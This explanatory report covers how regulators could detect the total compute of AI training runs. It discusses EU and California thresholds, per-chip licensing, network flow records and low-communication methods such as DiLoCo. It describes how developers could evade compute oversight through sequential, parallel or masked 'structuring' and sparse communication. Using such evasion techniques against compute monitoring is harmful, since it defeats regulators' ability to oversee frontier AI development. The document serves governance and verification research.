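# AI training runs spread across many licensed chips, and how their total compute can be detected

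## What a per-chip budget measures and what it misses

Developers train large AI models on specialized processors, usually thousands of them working together for weeks or months. The amount of arithmetic this takes is one of the few facts about a model that someone can estimate before the model exists, and governments have started to write such amounts into law. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that makes up most of training. A training run is the whole computation that produces one trained model, on however many chips, and its training compute is the total number of FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article on these rules, likens that total to the distance a car has traveled. A chip's performance, in FLOP per second, then corresponds to the car's speed.

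Several researchers have proposed enforcing compute limits inside the chips. Each chip would need a license for a fixed number of operations and would stop working once it had used them up. But the legal limits apply to a whole model, and a large training run spreads its operations across so many chips that no single licensed chip performs an unusual number of them.

Regulators chose compute as a measure because it roughly tracks how capable a model will be. A model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute rises, though particular abilities arrive less predictably. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies. However, the measure becomes less reliable over time because better algorithms deliver the equivalent of a doubling of compute about every nine months, according to estimates in *The Role of Compute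 Thresholds for AI Governance*. The paper therefore treats a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny, not as a judgment of how dangerous a model is.

### The thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU amended the Act this year and postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems,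 but the National Law Review notes that the duties for the largest general-purpose models kept their original dates.

In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably cross the 10^25 threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. The Act allows an update but contains no formula for one.

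California's threshold is ten times higher. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires their largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above the same threshold to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

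Counts of training compute differ in what they include. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. The EU adds operations used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, and California's law also counts later fine-tuning. In every case, the developer supplies the figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to check that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

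### Licenses that run out

Licensing chips by the operation would be one way to do this. The idea, often called offline licensing, appeared in early 2024 in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, and in parallel work by Kulp and colleagues at RAND. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) gives the most detailed account of how it would work.

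In Petrie's design, a license is a small file containing one chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance. The regulator signs the file cryptographically. When the chip starts up, it checks that the signature is genuine, that the license belongs to this chip and that the serial number is higher than any it has already used. It then adds the allowance to an internal meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts, looks for another license and does not compute without one.

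Petrie's scheme meters clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits, rather than FLOP, because every AI chip already tracks cycles and they correspond closely to time in use. A cycle spent waiting for data uses as much of the allowance as a cycle full of multiplications, so the meter gives an upper limit on the arithmetic done, not the actual amount. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists arithmetic-unit uses, memory traffic, energy and data sent between chips as other quantities to meter, and suggests that several meters together would be harder to falsify than one.

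Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles. A current data-center chip runs at a little under two billion cycles a second, so that allowance lasts about six days of continuous use. The owner would therefore have to renew often, which gives the regulator its power. For each renewal, the owner submits a list of chip identities, and the regulator can approve, ask questions or decline. It can stop licensing chips that an inspector finds missing, or withhold licenses generally if a dangerous capability is discovered. Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), call this ability to withhold licenses a pause button.

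There is less agreement on who should hold the signing key. CNAS allows for either the manufacturer or a regulator. Petrie prefers that a regulator approve licenses and manufacturers only distribute them, because refusing a customer is bad publicity for a manufacturer.

None of this is in routine use for AI governance, although Intel already sells licenses that unlock functions on some of its processors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has counters for floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and did not protect them from tampering by the chip's owner. In 2024, Petrie thought a firmware version could reach existing chips within a year. In 2026, Ansari still listed tamper-resistant metering among the mechanisms that need research and development.

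Several parties could also share control of the signature. Petrie suggests this as protection against theft, since one stolen key is useless if two-thirds of a group of regulators must sign. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), describes chips that begin a frontier training run, one at the leading edge of capability, only after all the parties have approved it cryptographically. No company or government could then train such a model alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a militarily strong state that is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its strength while it lasts, and that a durable say over how others use their chips would ease that pressure.

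Joint approval makes sense only for the largest runs. A handful of developers work at that scale, and a committee of states can manage a few approvals a year. If the same committee had to sign every six-day renewal for every hospital, startup and weather service, any member could hold up ordinary work in another member's country, and few governments would accept that. So the regime needs two tracks, with routine licenses from one regulator and joint approval above a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. Putting an application on the right track requires knowing which run the chip will serve, and Petrie's license has no entry for that. The regulator could ask on the application form, but would then depend on the applicant's answer.

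### The 29,000-chip example

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Real runs reach only part of the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another, and 40% is a reasonable figure. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, put the typical length of a frontier run at about 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. One chip then contributes

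0.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 29,000 chips. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 takes about 2,900. Both numbers are small by the industry's standards. O'Gara and colleagues say frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s, and a cluster of that size would pass 10^26 in 29 days.

Each of the 29,000 chips has done one part in 29,000 of the threshold amount. Over the 100 days, each has used up about sixteen of Petrie's sample licenses, so the regulator has signed about 460,000 of them, all alike. A chip that spent the same period answering chatbot queries or simulating protein folding could show the same count. Every license is in order, but the regulator's records don't show the run-level total, the sum over all the chips in the run.

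Tightening the budget would restrict small users and deter only some large developers. Suppose the regulator halves it, so that a chip may do only 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP in any 100 days. A biology laboratory that runs eight H100s around the clock would have to stop after 50 days, even though all eight would have done less than a three-thousandth of 10^26 FLOP over the full 100 days. The developer of the large model would need 58,000 chips instead of 29,000. That expense would deter some developers, but those the threshold is meant to catch are the best able to pay it, and those with time to spare could run the original number of chips for twice as long.

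A low enough budget can guarantee that an owner stays under the threshold, but it would be unreasonably restrictive. For an owner with 100,000 chips, the limit would have to be 10^21 FLOP per chip, or 29 days of normal work in every 100. The chips would sit idle for the other 71 days, whether they were training one model or serving ten thousand customers. Two such owners could still exceed the threshold by pooling their chips.

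If the regulator renews each license on request, a smaller allowance makes the owner renew more often but does not reduce the total compute they can use. More frequent renewals let the regulator stop a known offender within days instead of months, but they do not help identify offenders.

### Three separate questions

The example mixes three things a regulator might want to know: how much work one chip did, which chips worked together, and what they produced. A per-chip budget measures the first, and does so well if nobody can tamper with the meter. The other two need different evidence. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat compute accounting, cluster configuration and workload verification as distinct technical problems. They warn that unless the devices in a run are known, a developer can report only some of them, and every signed measurement in the report will still be true.

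A per-chip budget accurately measures how much computation each chip has done, much as an odometer measures distance. But readings from 29,000 chips do not show whether the chips worked together on one training run or on separate jobs, or what they were computing.

Ownership records can narrow the search for large training runs, but they don't show how the chips are used. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk proposed a registry of advanced chips, based on the serial numbers that manufacturers already attach. It acknowledged that an owner's many chips could be working on many small projects, so a regulator would need some further way to tell whether they all served a single run. The essay proposed requiring developers to register large runs in advance, which relies on developers being honest.

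The EU's compute total for a model includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so it can cover work done months apart on machines that never exchanged data during pre-training. To add up those operations, a regulator must trace them to the model they helped make, because proof that a group of chips worked together would still miss some of the operations.

### Compute structuring

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer who breaks a larger sum into deposits of $9,000 to avoid the report commits an offense called structuring, even if the money is clean. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues applied the term to customers who might split a training run among several data centers or cloud companies. Compute structuring now means splitting or altering computing work so that no part of it triggers a rule. Seferis and Fist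 distinguish three forms.

Sequential structuring splits a training run into jobs that run one after another, each below the reporting threshold. One job partly trains the model and saves its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A later job loads those weights and continues training, perhaps under another account or with another provider. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward and economical form of structuring because the training hardly changes.

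In parallel structuring, also called disaggregated structuring, the pieces of the training run are carried out at the same time. Each account or provider trains a copy of the model, called a replica, on its own share of the data, and the replicas combine their updates at intervals. This is harder to do well because the replicas must stay in step over slower connections. It also produces communication between sites, which an investigator can look for.

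In masked structuring, the customer disguises training as some other kind of computing without changing the amount of compute. This makes it harder to tell what the chips are producing, whereas sequential and parallel structuring make it harder to add up the total compute.

The bank comparison understates the weakness of per-chip budgets. A depositor has to divide the money to stay under the reporting threshold, but a developer doesn't have to do anything to stay under a per-chip limit, because an ordinary run in a single building is already divided among 29,000 chips. Structuring becomes a problem only once a regulator adds chips together, within a building or within one provider's records. A developer could then evade the limit by moving part of the work outside the group of chips the regulator counts.

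### Distributed and decentralized training

A training run can span several sites without evading anything. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that policy writing often confuses. Distributed training uses computers at several distant sites under one coordinating party, while decentralized training uses computers that many parties contribute, with none in charge.

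Developers distribute training for different reasons. Companies do it mainly because of electricity: the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts by 2025, and several smaller sites can be easier to power than one very large one. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data center, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Decentralized projects want models that no large company owns. Kryś and colleagues give the example of INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet on chips from many contributors. They add that no project was fully decentralized yet, because some organization still ran part of the process.

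The number of parties in a run matters more to a regulator than the number of sites. A distributed run is controlled by one company, which knows the run's total compute and can be required to declare it, with penalties for lying. If the company hides the total by spreading the work across providers, a tactic called parallel structuring, there is still one company to hold responsible. In a fully decentralized run, perhaps nobody would know the total, and each contributor could truthfully report only the small amount of compute its own machines had done.

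O'Gara and colleagues judge that decentralized training would do the most damage to limits on cluster size and to signed evidence about workloads. It would do less damage to per-chip licensing, because a chip in someone's home needs its license renewed just as one in a data center does. That holds only for chips built to require a license, and decentralized projects hope to use consumer hardware, among other sources. Even with licensed chips, a regulator must identify which ones are taking part in a forbidden run before it can switch them off.

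## What wiring and network traffic reveal about a single run

Chips that train the same model have to exchange data, usually several times a minute, while chips on unrelated jobs have little reason to exchange any. Someone who watches a data center's network can therefore learn which chips work together, information that license records leave out. How much they learn depends on where in the network they look and whether the user is trying to hide.

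### Why the chips in a run exchange data

A model is trained in steps. In each step, the training program runs a batch of data through the model, measures the errors in its predictions and calculates a gradient, a list of corrections with one for each of the model's weights, or parameters. It then applies the corrections and begins the next step. One chip can do all of this for a small model, but a large model does not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights, which take up 1.34 terabytes at two bytes each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 17 of them, and training needs several times more memory than that. Training a single copy of the model would also take far too long. Engineers therefore divide the work among many chips, in four main ways.

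In data parallelism, several replicas train at once, and each arrives at a different gradient because its data differ. If each applied only its own corrections, the replicas would drift apart and become separate models. To prevent this, they average their gradients at the end of every step, in an operation called an all-reduce, and all apply the same average. In one common form, N replicas pass data around a ring. Each cuts its gradient into N pieces, and the pieces collect contributions as they travel, so that after N − 1 moves every replica holds one finished piece. Another N − 1 moves carry the finished pieces to all the others. Each replica has then sent

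2 × (N − 1)/N × the size of the gradient.

When two replicas combine their gradients, each sends an amount of data equal to the size of the gradient. With several hundred replicas, each sends nearly twice that. Large clusters usually combine gradients in stages, as Seferis and Fist describe, adding them up within each server before combining the servers' totals.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer of the model among chips. Each chip multiplies by its own share of the layer's weights, and the chips must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. They do this for every layer, both when the model makes its predictions and when the program works backward through the layers to compute the gradient.

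Pipeline parallelism places consecutive layers of a model on different chips. Each chip passes its results to the next and later receives gradients back from it. Engineers split the batch into small portions so that the later chips don't sit idle while the earlier ones process the whole batch.

Expert parallelism applies only to "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many specialized sub-networks, called experts, and use a few of them for each token (a fragment of text). The experts are on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back.

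Large runs combine these methods. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Alibaba Cloud uses to find faults in its training network, and gives the example of a run on 512 chips. The run has eight replicas, each replica has eight pipeline stages, and each stage spreads its layers over eight chips (8 × 8 × 8 = 512). Over the network, a chip in this run exchanges data with only nine others: its seven counterparts in the other replicas and its two neighbors in the pipeline.

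Most pairs of chips in the same run never exchange data directly, so an observer who checked them pair by pair would wrongly conclude that most were unrelated. The observer has to follow chains of exchanges instead. If chip A exchanges data with B, and B with C, then all three probably belong to one run.

### Which exchanges leave the node

Engineers place the most frequent exchanges on the fastest links. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta did this for its Llama 4 models. Tensor-parallel traffic stays within a node, because the chips can do little else until it arrives. Expert and pipeline traffic, which has medium-sized messages, uses the next-fastest links. Data-parallel traffic is very large, but it can use the slower, outermost links because much of it can travel while the chips are still calculating.

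Links inside a server are much faster than links between servers. The direct links between Nvidia's A100 chips inside a server carry about 600 gigabytes per second, while the network cards in Alibaba's servers carry 25 or 50 gigabytes per second (200 or 400 gigabits). Delay also grows with distance. In Meta's network, a message to another rack takes seven times as long as one within the same rack, a message to another zone of the building takes 15 times as long, and a message to a different building takes 30 times as long.

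This arrangement helps an observer because the all-reduce, which ties all the replicas together, usually crosses the outer links, and those are the easiest to watch. But in Alibaba's servers, each of the eight chips has its own network card, and the third card in one server normally exchanges data only with the third card in other servers. Data going from the third chip in one server to the fifth chip in another first moves between chips inside the sending server. The 512-chip run would therefore appear on the network as eight separate groups of 64 chips. To see that they are one run, the observer also needs an inventory showing which network cards share a server.

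### What the wiring shows

Cabling limits which chips could work together in a conventional run, meaning one with an all-reduce after every step. This limit differs greatly between network layers.

The eight chips of a typical server can safely count as one unit. On Alibaba's cloud, 83% of containers, the software packages in which customers run their jobs, use all eight network cards. At the rate worked out earlier, eight H100s would do about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP in 100 days, far less than the 10^26 a regulator would be looking for. One of Nvidia's newer racks, in which fast copper links join 72 chips, would also fall short.

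According to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by nacicankaya updated in April 2026, Google's "pods" can join more than 9,000 of the company's own AI chips before traffic has to pass to the next layer of the network. Even if those chips were no faster than an H100, 9,000 of them would do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, three times the EU's threshold. An observer who watched only the links between pods could miss a run of that size. Traffic inside Nvidia's racks is also hard to observe, because it travels over copper links, and copying a signal from those requires the manufacturer's help.

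The data center fabric consists of the switches and optical fibers that connect racks. Meta's fabric joins racks into zones, zones into buildings, and several neighboring buildings into one network of more than 100,000 chips. The links between zones and between buildings can carry 1/2.8 of what the chips could send at full speed. In the network Meta built for Llama 3, the links between zones could carry 1/7, and Meta raised the capacity to support larger training runs. Such an upgrade is some evidence that a developer plans larger training runs, since copies of a finished model that answer users' questions do not need to exchange data with one another.

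Chips wired together can run many small jobs instead of one large one, so the wiring alone doesn't show that a large run took place. Alibaba's monitoring system covered more than 40,000 network cards, about one for each chip, which were serving roughly 2,000 training jobs at the same time, or about 20 chips per job on average. If those chips had been H100s and had all served one run, as the wiring would permit, they could have passed 10^26 FLOP in less than 100 days.

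For a time, US rules relied on whether chips could be connected. As Ansari recounts, Executive Order 14110 required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had network links of more than 100 gigabits per second. That computing threshold equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, more than three times as many as a developer needs to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The test was easy to apply because an official could read both numbers off a specification sheet. But it would have covered a cluster that only served chatbot users and missed a cluster of 50,000 chips training a frontier model.

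Wiring is much better at ruling out shared runs than at confirming them. Two groups of chips without an adequate link between them cannot share a conventional run, and an inspector can check for a link by following the cables instead of relying on the owner's word. nacicankaya considers a wire's location better evidence than the address information in the data it carries, since software can change that information. If the chips do have an adequate link, the regulator needs to know what passed over it to tell whether they shared a run.

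### Training traffic and inference traffic

Much of the work AI chips do is either training or inference (running a finished model to answer requests). In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate how much data moves between nodes during each, using DeepSeek-R1 as their example. They assume that each node holds a whole copy of the model.

In training, the gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per entry, it takes up

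671 × 10^9 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 × 10^12 bytes.

In each step, a node sends and receives a total of about 2.7 × 10^12 bytes, split equally between the two. If a step takes ten seconds, the node's traffic averages about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second.

In inference, a node receives text and returns text, and no other node needs to know about either. Sarbakysh and Moskvin take a node of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens per second, and allow two bytes per token:

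72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second.

Training therefore needs nearly 200,000 times as much communication.

The exact ratio depends on rough assumptions, but training produces far more traffic than inference even when those assumptions change. Liu and colleagues give 30 seconds as a typical training step on Alibaba's cloud, which would cut the training figure to a third. DeepSeek did some of its training arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), and exchanging gradients in that form would halve the training traffic. For inference, two bytes per token is the minimum. nacicankaya estimates about 250 bytes per token with the labels and formatting that commercial services add, which would raise the inference node's traffic to 180 million bytes per second. With all three changes, training still produces about 250 times as much traffic as inference.

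A small experiment supports this. Sarbakysh and Moskvin connected two nodes with two A100s each, as part of a prototype for capping the bandwidth between nodes. Training an 8-billion-parameter model sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the nodes, while answering text queries sent about 10 kilobytes per second and generating images sent up to 700 kilobytes per second. However, a production cluster has far more than four chips, and the models were small enough to fit on one or two chips.

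Where the observer measures traffic matters more than the exact numbers, because the calculation works only if the measurement is taken around a whole copy of the model. DeepSeek has served its models from units of up to 18 servers. Chips within such a unit exchange data constantly, since tensor and expert parallelism are as useful for inference as for training. An observer who measured traffic between individual servers would therefore see heavy communication during both training and inference.

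Loading a model onto an inference node also briefly looks like training. The weights take up as much space as the gradient, so loading them moves as many bytes into the node as one training step does. But loading happens once and in one direction, whereas a training run exchanges data in both directions every few seconds for months. Repeated transfers are therefore a better sign of training than a single large one.

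Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is a harder case. The model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Most of the computing goes into producing the answers, which is inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their comparison holds mainly for pre-training and may not carry over to this stage. The chips that produce the answers count toward the run's total compute, but their traffic may resemble that of chips serving customers. An observer who counted only the chips taking part in an all-reduce would underestimate the run's compute, perhaps by a lot.

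The same arithmetic applies at the edge of a site, where a few fibers carry all traffic in and out. nacicankaya estimates that a data center with 200,000 chips, all serving users, would send out about 600 gigabits per second. One replica of the 671-billion-parameter model, sending its gradient to another site every ten seconds, would alone produce more than 1,000 gigabits per second. A conventional run between distant sites would therefore be hard to overlook if someone measured the traffic there.

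### Finding the members of a run in flow records

Operators of large clusters already monitor their networks to find faults. On many shared training platforms, the switches copy information about passing data to a monitoring system, which keeps logs, called flow records, of how much data each machine sent to each other machine and when. Encrypting the data does not hide these amounts. Because flow records do not require anyone to read the content, a regulator could use them without seeing a developer's code, data or weights.

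Training leaves unusually regular flow records. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) contrasts training traffic with ordinary cloud traffic, which is predictable in bulk but random in detail. Training traffic is predictable in detail too, because the division of work among the chips determines which chips send what data to which others. According to *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026), a training cluster produces many flows of identical size at fixed intervals, and the largest reach gigabytes. The traffic is so regular that a simulator that skipped the steady periods ran 120 times faster for a GPT-type model, and its estimates of transfer times were off by only about 1%.

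A program can then group chips into jobs mostly by following chains of network traffic. It links every pair of network cards that repeatedly exchange large amounts of data, groups cards that are connected directly or through other cards, and merges groups that share a server. It must leave out shared equipment, because if a thousand jobs read data from the same storage machines, links through those machines would make them all look like one run. It must also track time, because a chip may serve one job in the morning and another in the afternoon. On Alibaba's cloud, more than half of the containers last less than an hour.

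Alibaba's system finds structure in even cruder data. Liu and colleagues could not see how customers had divided up their models, and for privacy reasons they did not want to interfere with the software inside the containers. They therefore used only the amount of data passing through each network card, sampled once a second. The traffic comes in bursts, with a large one at the end of each step when the replicas combine their gradients. Chips in the same position in different replicas have bursts with the same rhythm because they do the same work on different data.

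The system describes each card's rhythm with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, and then groups cards with similar rhythms. The groups must be as equal in size as possible, the typical group size must divide the total number of cards evenly, and no group may contain two cards from the same server. In the 512-chip example, the correct result is 64 groups of eight cards. The group size gives the number of replicas, and the number of groups gives the number of chips in each replica. Small delays between bursts show the order of the pipeline stages, since earlier stages have their bursts first.

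The system ran in production for more than ten months on a cloud with over 40,000 chips. Two mid-range servers were enough to process the data, and the software added to each container used about 1% of a processor and 35 megabytes of memory. The cost of the analysis is therefore unlikely to be an obstacle for a regulator.

How accurately the system groups chips is less certain. Liu and colleagues report 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall for detecting network faults, meaning that 98.2% of its alarms were real and it caught 99.3% of real faults. Neither figure measures how often it grouped chips correctly. They do give indirect support, because the system tests only the connections it infers that the training uses, and it would probably have missed more faults if those inferences had often been wrong. But the system already had a list of the containers in each job, because customers order them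 from Alibaba. A regulator may not have such a list, and discovering a job is harder than working out the roles of chips within a known one.

Flow records count bytes, not FLOP, so they cannot measure a run's total compute. But once a regulator knows which chips belong to a run, it can add up their metered use to get an upper limit on that total. Most groups would need no further attention, because reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s. The longest-lived container in Alibaba's data lasted 19 days, and a job that kept 2,048 chips busy for that long would have used about 39,000 chip-days, little more than 1% of that amount. A long run can stop and restart in new containers, though, so the regulator would have to connect the successive groups before adding up their use.

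### When the user does not cooperate

Alibaba's customers had no reason to hide anything, since the monitoring kept their jobs from failing. Even so, Liu and colleagues say the method can group cards wrongly when customers are only debugging a model or when they use a new form of parallelism. They report no trial with customers who were trying to make it fail. Ansari finds the same gap in research on classifying workloads more generally, where the good results come from cooperative users. A developer facing a legal threshold would have a reason to change its traffic pattern, and the error rate in that situation is unknown.

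Some evidence would be harder to remove than the rhythm of the bursts. In a conventional run, the replicas must exchange gradients to remain copies of one model, and exchanging them more slowly delays the run. The chips also depend on one another. On Alibaba's network, adding ten microseconds to a message's round trip can slow training by about 20%, and a connection failure lasting more than four seconds can crash the entire job. Chips that repeatedly stop and restart at the same moments are probably part of the same run, even if their traffic looks irregular.

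The reliability of traffic records also depends on who keeps them. A customer who rents chips does not control the provider's switches and cannot easily alter their logs. Cloud networks normally keep customers apart, so heavy traffic between the jobs of two supposedly unrelated customers would be suspicious. A company that owns its data center controls the switches, the logs and the software that reports them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their own monitor would be trivial to fool because it runs on the developer's machines. A regulator who distrusts the owner would need independent equipment on the links, such as the network taps that nacicankaya proposes, or measurements signed by the hardware.

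Even accurate records cover only one network. As Ansari points out, each cloud provider sees only its own part of a run that uses several providers. Regular data exchange among many chips also does not prove that they are training a model, because weather simulations and other scientific programs do this too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test any such programs. Flow records are therefore more useful to a regulator for making a short list of large groups of chips to ask about than for proving a violation.

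The short list would also miss a run whose replicas seldom communicate. Training normally uses an all-reduce after every step, but replicas can train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. This removes most of the traffic that makes a conventional run easy to detect.

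## How low-communication training works

In low-communication training, the replicas train separately and become slightly different models. They then merge into one model, and each replica resumes training from it. The traffic an observer could see depends on how often the replicas merge and how much data they exchange each time.

The idea came from federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in 2017 for training on phones. Each phone trains a copy of a model on its owner's data and a server averages the copies, so the data never leave the phone. Local SGD is a closely related method named after stochastic gradient descent, the basic procedure for using gradients to reduce a model's errors. Local SGD did not look promising at scale, because Ortiz and colleagues reported in 2021 that it produced worse image-recognition models with 16 or more copies.

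Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) got much better results with language models by changing how the copies merge. Most later methods build on their method, *DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication training).

### The DiLoCo algorithm

A round begins with all k replicas holding the same weights, θ_old. Each replica then takes H training steps on its own share of the data. For these "inner" steps it uses AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models (an optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). Replica i finishes with weights θ_i and subtracts them from the weights it started with:

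Δ_i = θ_old − θ_i

The result is a pseudo-gradient. Like a gradient, it has one number for each weight, but it sums up H steps of training instead of one. The replicas now communicate for the only time in the round, using an all-reduce to average their pseudo-gradients:

Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_k) / k

An "outer" optimizer applies the average to the old weights. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, write as

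m_new = β × m_old + Δ
θ_new = θ_old − α × (Δ + β × m_new)

Here m is a running total of past averages, β sets how slowly old averages lose weight in it, and α is the outer learning rate, which scales the whole change. Every replica starts the next round from θ_new.

Suppose two replicas start with a weight of 1.00 and finish at 0.90 and 0.96. Their pseudo-gradients for that weight are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. With an outer learning rate α = 1 and momentum coefficient β = 0, the new weight is 0.93, halfway between the two, and the method is ordinary federated averaging. Douillard and colleagues used α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, which would change the weight in the first round by 0.7 × (0.07 + 0.9 × 0.07) ≈ 0.093, slightly more than the 0.07 from plain averaging. If every later round also produced an average of 0.07, the accumulated momentum m would grow toward 0.7 and the change toward 0.49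 per round, seven times the average. If the pseudo-gradients kept changing sign, they would mostly cancel out in m.

Outer momentum amplifies the changes that the replicas agree on round after round. When Sarfi and colleagues removed it while training a model with 512 million weights, the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.76 to 2.87. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69.

H controls the trade-off between communication and quality. As H grows, the replicas drift further apart, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that their average becomes a worse approximation of the result of closely synchronized training. The loss in quality can be small. When Douillard and colleagues raised H from 50 to 1,000, communication fell by a factor of 20 and perplexity, another measure of prediction error, rose by 2.9%. They chose an H of 500.

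In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight replicas of a 150-million-weight model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Ordinary data-parallel training with the same amount of data and compute reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as much. A slower form of ordinary training, which took eight times as many steps on smaller batches, did better than both at 14.72. DiLoCo also tolerated lost messages. When each replica had a 50% chance of missing each exchange, perplexity rose by only 2.1%. But the largest model in these experiments had 400 million weights, which was tiny even by 2023 standards.

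### How much data an exchange takes

A model with 10 billion weights in 16-bit form has a pseudo-gradient of

10 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 20 GB.

If a training step takes ten seconds and the replicas exchange 20 GB after each one, the traffic averages 2 GB per second. If they exchange it every 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds, the average is 4 MB per second. That is 32 megabits per second, which many household connections can carry. (These figures are for two replicas. With many, they nearly double.)

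In the original version of DiLoCo, though, the chips wait while all the data is sent at once. Sending 20 GB over a line of one gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. A conventional run would pause that long after every ten-second step, making it too slow to be practical. The DiLoCo run pauses once every 83 minutes and loses about 3% of its time.

An observer monitoring the network at the edge of the site would see a burst of traffic lasting nearly three minutes, then more than an hour with none. The pattern is still regular, but detecting it would take many hours of flow records instead of a few minutes' worth.

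### Results at larger scales

DiLoCo's relevance to regulation depends on how it performs with larger models, because a training run for a model of 400 million weights is too small to need a license. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of seven sizes between 35 million and 2.4 billion weights, with one, two, four and eight replicas and H = 30. They tuned the settings separately for each combination, fitted curves to the results, and used the curves to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion weights.

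The table shows how much DiLoCo's loss differed from that of ordinary data-parallel training on the same amount of data. A plus sign means DiLoCo did worse.

| Weights in the model | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not reported |
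| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and with two replicas it disappears. Even the largest penalty at 10 billion weights is small, since a loss 0.3% higher corresponds to a model about 3% smaller on the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training.

The fitted curves for DiLoCo with four replicas and for ordinary training cross at about 4 billion weights, so DiLoCo should have been ahead beyond that size. In the actual runs, it was still slightly behind at 4 billion and 10 billion. The comparison is rougher at those two sizes because the runs used predicted settings instead of tuned ones, but the results don't support assuming that DiLoCo's penalty keeps falling at frontier scale.

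Adding replicas has a clearer cost. Charles and colleagues also fitted one formula to all the DiLoCo results, with N for the number of weights and M for the number of replicas:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Each doubling of the replicas raises the loss by about 0.8%. Sarfi and colleagues went further, to 32 replicas of a 512-million-weight model with H = 50, and found that each doubling raised the loss by about 2%. A developer who wants a good model therefore has a reason to use a few large groups of chips instead of hundreds of small ones.

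Each group of chips still trains in the conventional way internally, which helps a regulator. If a developer divided a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among eight groups, each would have about 3,600 H100s and perform 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold. Low-communication training hides the connection between the groups, but each group remains as visible as any other cluster of its size.

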